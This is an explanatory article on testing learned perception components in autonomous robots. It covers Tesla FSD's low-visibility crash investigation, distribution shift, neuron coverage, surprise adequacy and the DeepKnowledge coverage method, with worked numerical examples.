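# Automated quality assurance for learned perception in autonomous robots

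## Learned perception in robots and the problem of new surroundings

Autonomous robots, such as warehouse vehicles, driverless cars and underwater survey craft, increasingly rely on deep neural networks to turn camera images and other sensor readings into information the rest of the software can act on, such as the presence of a person ahead, the edge of a lane or a distance. A learned perception component consists of such a network and the code that prepares its input and cleans up its output. Quality assurance for these components means establishing how well they perform and whether that is good enough for the job. This is difficult because a network that scores well on images from one place can do badly in another, and the problem may go unnoticed until the robot collides with something.

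### The low-visibility crashes

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* reports that this crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The agency asked whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed in the software since. The investigation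 covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, and the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, that step means the agency has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. It is not a finding that a defect exists. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related.

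NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) recounts that Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, and added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. The agency's question has now narrowed to whether that software works. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

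In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, with answers due on 12 August. Several of the requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) could serve as a checklist for anyone testing a perception system. The agency asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training, validation and test sets contained, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses the visibility software produced. It also asked at what distance the system detects an object in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. Few of the answers are public. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's case page were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

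The case remained unresolved in late 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in mid-October, treats the investigation as still under way. On 21 November Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access drivers. In its announcement, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the company claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases". Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that Tesla did not disclose the basis of that comparison, so the figure is of little use as evidence about fog. The nine crashes do establish that the conditions at issue were ordinary, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of miles that FSD drove in such conditions.

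### What the component computes, and how to score it

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the new numbers on. After dozens of layers, a detector outputs candidate boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "pallet" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then discards the boxes below a confidence threshold and removes duplicates. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running labelled images through the network, measuring how far the output is from the labels, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

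Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1. Shifting one of them sideways by a quarter of its width lowers the IoU to 0.75/1.25, or 0.6, and shifting it by half lowers the IoU to a third. A common rule counts a prediction as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box of the same class is at least 0.5. A prediction that matches nothing is a false positive, and so is a second box on a person the detector has already found. Recall is the share of objects present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its predictions that are correct.

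Both numbers depend on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold raises recall but usually produces more false positives. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes. (Some benchmarks also average over several IoU cut-offs.) mAP is useful for ranking detectors but is a poor measure of safety. Suppose one detector has an average precision of 0.70 for people, 0.95 for pallets and 0.93 for forklifts, and a second has 0.90, 0.82 and 0.80. The first has the higher mAP, 0.86 to 0.84, but it is plainly the wrong choice for a vehicle that shares its aisles with people. The vehicle also runs at a single threshold, so its builders need to know the recall and false positives for people at that threshold.

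### How the data shift

Developers normally hold back part of their labelled data and test on it after training, which catches a network that has merely memorised its training images. It does not test the network on a different data domain, meaning a set of inputs that share conditions such as site, season, sensor or weather. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, call this the core of the problem, because the training and test samples come from one distribution while a robot's inputs may come from another, and then the test score does not meaningfully predict performance on the robot. More test images from the old domain will not help. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, the statistical uncertainty is about 1.4 percentage points either way, but that margin covers only chance variation within the old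 domain.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it now receives. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a person detector on a warehouse vehicle might have a recall of 98% in bright aisles and 80% in dim ones. If 95% of the people in the test set stand in bright aisles, the overall recall is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80%, or 97.1%. If the vehicle then moves to a warehouse where 60% of the people stand in dim aisles, recall falls to 0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 80%, or 87.2%. The network has not changed, but it now misses people more than four times as often.

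That example is an easy case because the test set contained some dim aisles. Anyone who knew the new mix of lighting could have calculated the 87.2% in advance by reweighting the old results. If the test set had contained no dim aisles, the 80% figure would have been missing, and reweighting could not have supplied it. This is why it matters how many foggy images Tesla's test sets contained. Dense fog is also a problem because the image may contain no trace of the pedestrian, in which case retraining cannot help.

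Label shift is a change in how often each answer is the right one, while each kind of object still looks the same. For example, the detector might only report whether each frame contains a person, with a recall of 97% and false alarms on 2% of empty frames. The table covers 10,000 frames at three sites.

| Frames with a person | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
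| 1,000 (the test site) | 970 | 30 | 180 | 84% | 97.9% |
| 100 (a quiet site) | 97 | 3 | 198 | 33% | 98.0% |
| 5,000 (a busy site) | 4,850 | 150 | 100 | 98% | 97.5% |

Accuracy, the share of all frames with the right answer, hardly changes. But at the quiet site, two in three alarms are false, and after enough needless stops, staff will be tempted to switch the detector off. At the busy site, the vehicle misses five times as many people as it did in the test, although recall is unchanged.

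Real moves combine both kinds of change. A foggy yard looks different and probably has fewer people in it. The right answers can also change, which is usually called concept shift. For instance, a site may start requiring its vehicles to stop for a guide dog that the old labels ignored. A new site may also contain objects that fit no class. Rahman and colleagues note that most networks rest on a closed-world assumption, that every input belongs to one of a known set of categories, and that networks often make errors with high confidence on data unlike their training data. A high confidence score in a new place is therefore weak evidence that the network's output is correct.

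### Why ordinary testing falls short

A standard way to find untested code is to measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. If a program contains the line "if the obstacle is closer than two metres, brake" and no test brings an obstacle that close, the coverage report shows that the braking branch never ran, and the programmer knows which test to write.

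Statement coverage doesn't work for a neural network, because the program runs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image. One photograph of an empty wall can therefore yield full coverage. The network distinguishes a person from a pillar through its weights and the values computed with them, and a report on executed lines includes neither. Researchers have therefore proposed coverage criteria that count neurons or combinations of features instead of lines. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop of 53 robotics and software specialists, calls it particularly crucial to assure that learned components will generalise to their physical surroundings, and extremely difficult where those surroundings are complex and involve people.

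The obvious remedy is to test on data from the new place. This data is easy to record but slow to label. A camera that saves ten frames a second produces 288,000 images in an eight-hour shift, and drawing boxes around the objects would take 2,400 hours at half a minute per image. The team can't label only the failures because it doesn't know where they are. A false positive is easier to find because the vehicle stops for nothing, but when the detector misses a person, the log shows an empty aisle. Even crashes can go uncounted. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

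### From new data to a decision

To address this problem, a team can rerun an automated quality assurance pipeline for every new site, season or software version. The pipeline has the following steps.

1. Collect data from the new domain, and record the conditions (lighting, weather, camera, time of day) with each image.
2. Score the test set with a test adequacy signal, a number meant to show how thoroughly the test set exercises the network. A low score sends the team back for more varied data.
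3. Estimate the network's performance in the new domain, from a small labelled sample or by label-free estimation, which predicts accuracy without any correct answers, and attach an uncertainty interval.
4. Compare the interval with a requirement that the team fixed beforehand.
5. Accept the component for the new domain, restrict where and how the robot may operate, or collect more data and retrain.

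The interval in the third step can change whether a component passes. Suppose the requirement is a recall of at least 95%. The team labels 100 people in images from the new warehouse, and the detector finds 97. A standard 95% interval for that proportion (Wilson's) runs from 91.5% to 99.0%, so the true recall may well be below the requirement. If the detector finds 970 out of 1,000, the estimate is still 97%, but the interval runs from 95.7% to 97.9% and the component passes. This arithmetic assumes independent samples. A thousand frames of one worker walking down one aisle are closer to one observation than to a thousand, so an automated pipeline that counts each frame separately will make the interval too narrow unless it includes a correction.

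Restricting a robot means narrowing its operational design domain, the conditions under which its makers specify that it may operate. For the warehouse vehicle these might be indoor aisles with a dry floor, a minimum light level and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. How often each condition will occur is described separately, in an operational profile. A restriction must also be enforced, and Rahman and colleagues describe run-time monitors that can hand control to a human, to a simpler and safer system or to a fail-safe mode when performance drops. Tesla's visibility software is a monitor of this kind, and its alleged defect is that it hands over control too late or not at all. NHTSA asked Tesla to reconcile public statements with the system's real capabilities, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a domain too wide for any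 test set to support.

Once the team retrains the model on images from the new warehouse, those images can no longer serve as an independent test. The team has to set aside or gather others before it runs the pipeline again.

The results of such a pipeline need an argument to connect them to safety, and engineers set that argument out in a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Reduced to three lines, one for the warehouse vehicle might read:

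- Claim: in the lit aisles of this warehouse, at up to 1.5 metres per second, the risk that the vehicle injures a person is acceptably low.
- Argument: the vehicle brakes whenever the detector reports a person within four metres, it can stop in less than that, and the detector reports people reliably enough in these aisles.
- Evidence: the detector found 970 of 1,000 people in labelled images from these aisles, and the vehicle stopped in time in every braking trial.

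Writing the argument down reveals a gap between the evidence, which counts people in single images, and the claim, which concerns encounters that each last many frames. A recall of 97% doesn't show how the misses are distributed. If the 3% of misses are random, the detector will almost certainly detect the person a frame or two later. But if they are all of people standing against the glare of the loading door, the vehicle may never detect such a person.

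## Neuron coverage and what it measures

A neural network runs the same code for every image, so a coverage criterion for networks has to count something other than lines of code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed counting neurons. Each neuron computes one of the numbers that a layer passes on, called the neuron's output. A high output strongly influences the neurons that follow, while an output of zero has no influence on them. If no test image raises a neuron's output, the tests have arguably left part of the network's learned logic untried, like a branch of code that never ran.

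Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks. Some networks classified digits, photographs, PDF files or Android apps, and others steered a car. The ten inputs executed all the code for every network but activated at most 33.1% of its neurons, and only 0.3% in one large photograph classifier. Neuron coverage therefore at least distinguishes a small test set from a large one, which code coverage cannot do.

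### Two criteria on a toy layer

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test set:

NC = (neurons with output > t for at least one input) / (all neurons)

(The formula that Pei and colleagues printed has "for all inputs" in place of "for at least one", but their text and experiments follow the definition given here.) Suppose a layer has four neurons and the test set has three images, with these outputs:

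| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Image B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Image C | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the images activate neurons 1 and 2, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Image B activates both, so the other two images add no coverage. The same test set scores 25% at a threshold of 0.75, 75% at 0.2 and 100% at 0. Pei and colleagues used 0 in most of their experiments and 0.75 when comparing neuron coverage with code coverage. Because the threshold varies and changes the score, a coverage percentage means little without it.

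Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the threshold with a finer scale. They record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divide that range into k equal sections and count the sections that the test set reaches. This is k-multisection neuron coverage:

KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose every neuron in the toy layer ranged from 0 to 1 during training and k is 4, so each section is 0.25 wide. Neuron 1 reaches the top section with images A and B and the bottom section with image C, so it covers two sections. Neurons 2 and 3 also cover two each, and neuron 4 covers only the bottom one. Coverage is therefore 7 of the 16 sections, or about 44%. Ma and colleagues set k to 1,000 or 10,000 in their experiments.

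They also defined criteria for outputs outside the training range. Each neuron has one region above its range and one below, so the four neurons in the toy layer have eight. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of these regions that the test inputs reach. If a foggy image raised neuron 4's output to 1.3, which is above its range, coverage would be 1/8. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so it would be 1/4. Top-k neuron coverage ignores ranges and gives the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. For k = 1 it is 50% here, because neuron 1 is the most active on images A and B and neuron 2 is the most active on image C.

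### Generating tests with neuron coverage

DeepXplore is also a program that generates tests. It takes several networks built for the same task and an unlabelled image that they all classify alike. Then it changes the pixels step by step so as to increase the sum

(the other networks' confidence in the original class) − λ₁ × (one network's confidence in that class) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

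until the networks disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms, and constraints keep the changes plausible, for example by allowing only a change in brightness. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on the original image and steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. From 2,000 starting images, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 such disagreements for each of three driving networks.

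Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool that applies neuron coverage to driving images and needs only one network. Using an activation threshold of 0.2, they tested three networks from a public competition that predict a steering angle from camera images. DeepTest blurs, brightens, rotates or shifts an image or adds artificial fog or rain, and a search keeps the combinations of changes that activate new neurons. Starting from 100 images, the search raised neuron coverage from 46% to 88% in one network and from 25% to 51% in another.

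DeepTest detects errors without new labels by using a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should behave when the input changes. Fog should hardly alter the correct steering angle, so the squared deviation of the network's angle from the human driver's must stay within λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images. With λ set to 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors, 130 of which the researchers judged to be false alarms on inspection. Most of the errors (4,448) came from a fog filter applied without reference to neurons, and 4,112 of those came from a single network. Rain accounted for 741, single distortions for 330 and the coverage-guided search for 820. The guided search had a high error rate, since it generated only 1,339 images. But it stacks several distortions on one image, and Tian and colleagues give no error count for distortions stacked at random, so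 the contribution of coverage is unclear.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether coverage varies with the network's output. The rank correlation between neuron coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for one network, but −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two. They took this as support for coverage as a measure of diversity, because all three correlations were statistically significant. But the two correlations near zero are weak support, and steering angle doesn't measure whether the network made an error. Retraining one network on a mix of original, foggy and rainy images did reduce its mean squared error on other foggy images, from 0.18 to 0.10.

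### Surprise adequacy

A count of neurons gives little information about any single image. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that one image may activate more neurons than another without being a better test. In the toy layer, each image alone has a k-multisection coverage of exactly 4/16, because each neuron's output falls in one section. Kim and colleagues proposed measuring how much the network's response to an image differs from its responses to the training data. They list the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for that image, which they call its activation trace, and compare the trace with those of the training images.

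Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one. Each training trace contributes a bell-shaped bump K, and the density at the new trace α(x) is the average height of the bumps there:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)), and LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Here n is the number of training images and xᵢ is the i-th image. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. To keep the computation manageable, Kim and colleagues use one layer and drop neurons whose output hardly varies. For classifiers, they compare an image only with training images of the class the network assigned to it.

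Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs no density estimate. If the network classifies a new image as a person, the method finds the closest training trace that the network also classifies as a person, at distance a. From that training trace it finds the closest one of any other class, at distance b. The surprise is

DSA(x) = a / b

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a divided by b, where a is the distance from a new image's activations to those of the nearest training image of the same class, here "person", and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of another class. If a is 2 and b is 8, the DSA is 0.25. If a is 6 and the nearest person image is the same, the DSA is 0.75, which places the new image much nearer the edge of what the network has learned as "person". A network that outputs a steering angle or a distance has no classes and so no such edge,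 and Kim and colleagues apply DSA only to classification.

Surprise coverage turns these values into a score for a whole test set. The tester chooses an upper limit, divides the range up to it into equal buckets and counts the buckets that contain at least one image. With a limit of 2 and ten buckets, three images with DSA values of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.75 fill two buckets, so coverage is 20%. The tester needs a limit because surprise has no maximum and a very surprising image may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign in a test of an animal classifier.

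Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise separates ordinary images from adversarial examples, which are images that an algorithm has altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. They fitted a simple classifier to the surprise values of 1,000 images of each kind and tested it on another 9,000 of each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored up to 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.945 on small colour photographs. Choosing retraining images across a wide range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. These results show that surprise responds to deliberate attacks, but fog and dim light alter images in other ways.

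The original method is also slow. Comparing 10,000 test images with 60,000 training images takes 600 million distance calculations. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, released an equivalent implementation that cuts evaluation time by up to 97%. They also reproduced parts of the original results and used handwritten digits to examine how well surprise detects out-of-distribution data.

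### Input distribution coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's input distribution coverage (2023) measures the variety of the images themselves. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. The method treats these numbers as features and counts how many combinations of their values the test set contains.

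The counting comes from combinatorial testing. If there are d features, each divided into v intervals, and the tester wants every combination of t features, the score in its simplest form is

coverage = (combinations that occur in the test set) / (C(d, t) × vᵗ)

where C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of d. Take three features, each either low or high, and t = 2. There are three pairs of features with four combinations each, so the total is 12. Three images with the values low-low-low, low-high-high and high-low-high contain nine of the 12, or 75%. A fourth image, high-high-low, supplies the rest.

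For a warehouse, such a score could show that the test set has dim images and images of distant people, but no dim images of distant people. However, the autoencoder learns its own features, which may not correspond to properties like brightness or distance. The score also depends on the images and the autoencoder, not on the perception network, so two detectors would get the same score on the same test set even if one were much better.

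### Whether coverage tracks faults

A coverage score is useful as evidence only if test sets with higher scores expose more faults. Early support for that link came largely from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues started with the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits and added 10,000 adversarial versions. In one small network, 10,000-section coverage rose from 39.7% to as much as 52.3%. They took this as a sign that higher coverage means a better chance of finding defects. But the enlarged set has twice as many images, and adding images can never lower coverage. A fair comparison would also measure coverage after adding 10,000 ordinary images, which their results do not include. Some criteria did not change when adversarial images were added. In another network, top-1 neuron coverage stayed at 61.5% with images from any of three attack algorithms.

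*Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading* (Li et al., 2019) argues that the apparent success of coverage criteria came from the adversarial attacks rather than from coverage. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were sparse in it. A search designed to find adversarial examples will therefore find them in both covered and uncovered regions.

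Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether raising neuron coverage improves a test set in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* They extended existing attack algorithms with a term that rewards activating more neurons. Raising coverage produced test sets that exposed fewer defects, contained less natural images and biased the network's predictions more towards particular classes. This is strong evidence against generating tests to increase neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using coverage to grade images that a robot has recorded, since nobody has altered those images to raise the score.

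DeepXplore's results also support this. Pei and colleagues ran the program on handwritten digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it. With the term, coverage rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and the number of disagreements fell each time, from 2,394 to 2,114 in total. The researchers consider this worthwhile because the images found with the term differed more from their starting images, and many disagreements may share one root cause. Their argument is reasonable, but they measured that difference in pixel values and did not count root causes.

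Full neuron coverage doesn't rule out faults. The test set for the PDF classifiers reached 100% coverage, yet DeepXplore still found 1,103, 789 and 1,253 disagreements for the three networks. Low coverage may still be a useful hint that a test set lacks variety. In Pei and colleagues' digit network, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, while images of different digits shared only 46, so a test set that lacked a digit would probably leave some neurons inactive.

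Coverage has also worked poorly for choosing which images to test first, a choice that matters when a team can label only a few. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found experimentally that prioritising tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient. One reason, given in *DeepGini* (2019) for k-multisection coverage, is that almost every individual test has the same score, which leaves little basis for ranking them.

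Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, published in *Software Quality Journal*. They observed that earlier studies had assumed a test oracle, a way to know the correct output for each input, which testers often lack. So they evaluated the metrics with metamorphic relations, the kind of rule DeepTest uses for steering. Some metrics proved useful measures of a test set's comprehensiveness in the correlation analysis, but the same metrics were not robust enough in a second analysis, of their invariability. The second result matters more for a robot builder, because a fixed pass mark such as "at least 80% coverage" makes sense only if the metric is stable.

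### Refined criteria

Defenders of coverage can reply that the early criteria counted the wrong things. Pei and colleagues, for example, imagine a network that sorts images into cars and faces and mistakes a clown for a car because of his red nose. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a clown, and neuron coverage would not reveal the gap. A photograph of an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a photograph of a red car activates the "red" neuron, so both neurons count as covered even though the combination is untested.

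Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) similarly objected in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training images can reach 100% neuron coverage. Their alternative adapts modified condition/decision coverage, a criterion from avionics software that requires tests to show each condition changing a decision by itself. In their version, two inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if both neurons' sums change sign between the inputs and no other neuron in the earlier layer changes sign. In their worked example, two inputs cover a pair because the first neuron goes from 0.4 to −1, the second goes from 0.8 to −14, and the other neurons in the first neuron's layer keep their signs.

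*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes other refinements. DeepCT counts combinations of neurons within a layer, which directly addresses the clown problem. DeepCon multiplies each neuron's output by the weight of its connection to the next layer, so it counts contributions instead of activations. Path-based criteria follow neurons across several layers, and TensorFuzz and DeepImportance cluster similar output patterns and count the clusters.

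The finer criteria are harder to satisfy by accident, but the number of items to cover grows quickly. If each of 100 neurons is either on or off, there are 19,800 on/off combinations across all pairs of neurons and nearly 1.3 million across all triples. By 2026 the criteria had become so numerous that *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) devotes a chapter to comparing what they count and how much computation they need. Finer counting doesn't settle the dispute about faults, because Sun and colleagues used adversarial examples as a stand-in for bugs, and Li and colleagues' objection applies to that evidence too.

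### The tools in 2026

Until recently, a team that wanted to compare these signals had to install a separate research prototype for each one, if a public version existed. ADEPT, the tool that Kao and colleagues released in 2026, runs 11 metrics from one command line. They include deep boundary coverage, which measures how test inputs cover the boundaries between classes, and two mutation scores, which give the share of deliberately altered copies of the network that the test set can tell from the original. The preparation differs considerably:

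| Metrics | Preparation before scoring |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, top-k coverage | None beyond loading the network |
| k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | Record every neuron's range of outputs on the training data |
| Likelihood-based and distance-based surprise adequacy | Record activation traces for the training data |
| Input distribution coverage | Supply a trained variational autoencoder |
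| Deep boundary coverage | Search for boundary points between pairs of classes |
| Mutation scores | Generate altered copies, either from the trained network or by introducing faults before training |

ADEPT can store most of this preparation and reuse it, which helps a team that scores a new test set for every site. Each run produces a report with the score, settings and time taken. But for metrics that need access to the network, ADEPT supports only models built with the Keras library, and it reads data only as NumPy arrays. A team whose detector uses PyTorch, another common library, would have to convert it first. Several of the metrics also assume that the network assigns each input to one class. An object detector outputs many boxes per image, so the team would have to decide what counts as the image's class.

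Interviews with industrial practitioners in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that such obstacles matter. According to Kao and colleagues, the practitioners found testing metrics hard to use because each tool has its own workflow, adoption takes a lot of effort, the tools integrate poorly with others and some techniques have no public implementation. They also had trouble deciding which metric to use. ADEPT removes much of the installation work but offers little help with choosing a metric, because Kao and colleagues report no experiment on which of the 11 scores best predicts faults.

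## DeepKnowledge, a coverage measure built for shifted data

None of the criteria in ADEPT accounts for where a robot will operate. A vehicle bound for a dim warehouse and one bound for a bright warehouse would get the same score from the same test set. In *DeepKnowledge*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024) tried to fix this by adding a second dataset from a different domain. They hypothesize that some neurons, which they call transfer knowledge neurons, respond to features that carry over from the training data to unfamiliar data. They argue that a test set should exercise these neurons more thoroughly than the rest because the network depends on them in new surroundings.

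The method therefore needs in-distribution data, which come from the same conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution data, which do not. For a person detector trained on pedestrians, Missaoui and colleagues would count pictures of cyclists as in-distribution and pictures of people half hidden behind a car as out-of-distribution. Neither dataset needs labels for this purpose, so a robotics team could use raw recordings from a new site.

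### Choosing the neurons

The program runs the trained network on both datasets without retraining it. For each image, it records which neuron in the whole network had the highest output and the value of that output. The image then counts as one of that neuron's preferred inputs.

Suppose neuron 7 had the highest output on two in-distribution images, with a value of 3 each time. Dividing each value by their sum gives the distribution (0.5, 0.5), which shows how the neuron's strongest responses are spread over its preferred inputs. On two out-of-distribution images, the same neuron came top with 4.5 and 0.5, so its second distribution is (0.9, 0.1). The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two distributions p and q are, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap:

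H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)² )

For neuron 7, the square roots are 0.707 and 0.707 in the first distribution and 0.949 and 0.316 in the second. The squared differences are 0.058 and 0.153, which add up to 0.211, so the distance is √0.211 / √2, or about 0.32. Missaoui and colleagues prefer neurons with a distance above 0.01 and no higher than 0.05, so neuron 7 is far above their range. To qualify, it would need a second distribution no further from the first than about (0.57, 0.43).

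The method also compares how many preferred inputs each neuron has in the two datasets. A neuron is "gained" if it has more in the out-of-distribution data than in the in-distribution data, "avoided" if it has fewer and "stable" if the numbers are equal. These are raw counts, so the labels also depend on how many images each dataset contains. Neuron 7 has two in each dataset, so it is stable, and the recommended settings drop it because they keep only gained neurons. The tester then takes a fixed share of the remaining candidates, between 10% and 50% in the experiments.

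Missaoui and colleagues chose the band and the gained neurons because these made full coverage hard to reach. With stable neurons, coverage on two of the datasets reached 100% using only a tenth of the candidates, and a score that is always 100% can't distinguish a good test set from a poor one. With gained neurons at small distances, coverage fell steadily as the researchers added neurons. Wanting a criterion that is hard to satisfy is reasonable, but the difficulty isn't evidence that the chosen neurons help the network in a new domain.

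### Scoring a test set

The rest of the method comes from DeepImportance, an earlier tool by one of the three researchers and other colleagues. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) looked for the neurons that contribute most to a network's decisions. They start from the output value behind the decision on one image and pass it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron receives a share, called its relevance, in proportion to its output multiplied by the weight of its connection. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 0.9 has two inputs. One has an output of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and the other has an output of 1 and a weight of 0.2, so they contribute 0.8 and 0.2 and receive relevances of 0.72 and 0.18. The researchers then rank the neurons by adding up these shares over many images.

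DeepKnowledge replaces this ranking with the Hellinger distance and the count of preferred inputs, but keeps the two stages that follow. In the first, k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts each chosen neuron's outputs on the training images into clusters of similar values. The program picks the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when values lie close to others in their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. In DeepKnowledge's experiments, each neuron had two to five clusters.

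Second, the program counts combinations. Suppose there are three neurons, and each has a "low" cluster centred on 0.2 and a "high" one centred on 0.8. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. An image that produces outputs of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7 belongs to low-high-high. The score, which Missaoui and colleagues call transfer knowledge coverage, is

coverage = (combinations that at least one test image reaches) / (product of the neurons' cluster counts)

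so a test set that reaches three of the eight combinations scores 37.5%.

This way of counting has a drawback for shifted data. The clusters come from the training images, and the program assigns each test image to the nearest combination of clusters. If fog pushed a neuron's output to 5, far above any output in training, transfer knowledge coverage would still count it as "high", just like an output of 0.7, whereas neuron boundary coverage would count it as new.

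### Retraining and coverage results

Missaoui and colleagues tested the method on four small image classifiers. Three were LeNets, a family of early, very small networks, and the fourth was ResNet18, which has 18 layers. The in-distribution data were handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The out-of-distribution data were pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST) and photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100).

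To find out whether the chosen neurons matter, the researchers split each test set 60/40, retrained the network with the images in the smaller part that most strongly activated those neurons, and measured accuracy on the larger part. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 97.75% to 98.84% for LeNet1 and from 98.10% to 99.04% for LeNet5. On SVHN, LeNet5 gained 0.61 percentage points and ResNet18 only 0.13. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 93.05% to 99.88%.

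For comparison, they also retrained the networks on images picked with randomly chosen neurons. Accuracy was lower than with DeepKnowledge's selection in all five cases, but in two of them by less than 0.4 points. LeNet1 fell to 91.69%, six points below its accuracy before retraining. Adding a few thousand ordinary digits would not normally lower accuracy this much, so the retraining procedure itself may have been unstable. In a third comparison, with adversarial images, accuracy was below 20% every time and as low as 6.69%, while guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. Results this poor make it of little use as a baseline. It is also puzzling that Missaoui and colleagues report selecting 6,000 images from the smaller part of MNIST's 10,000 test images, which should contain only 4,000.

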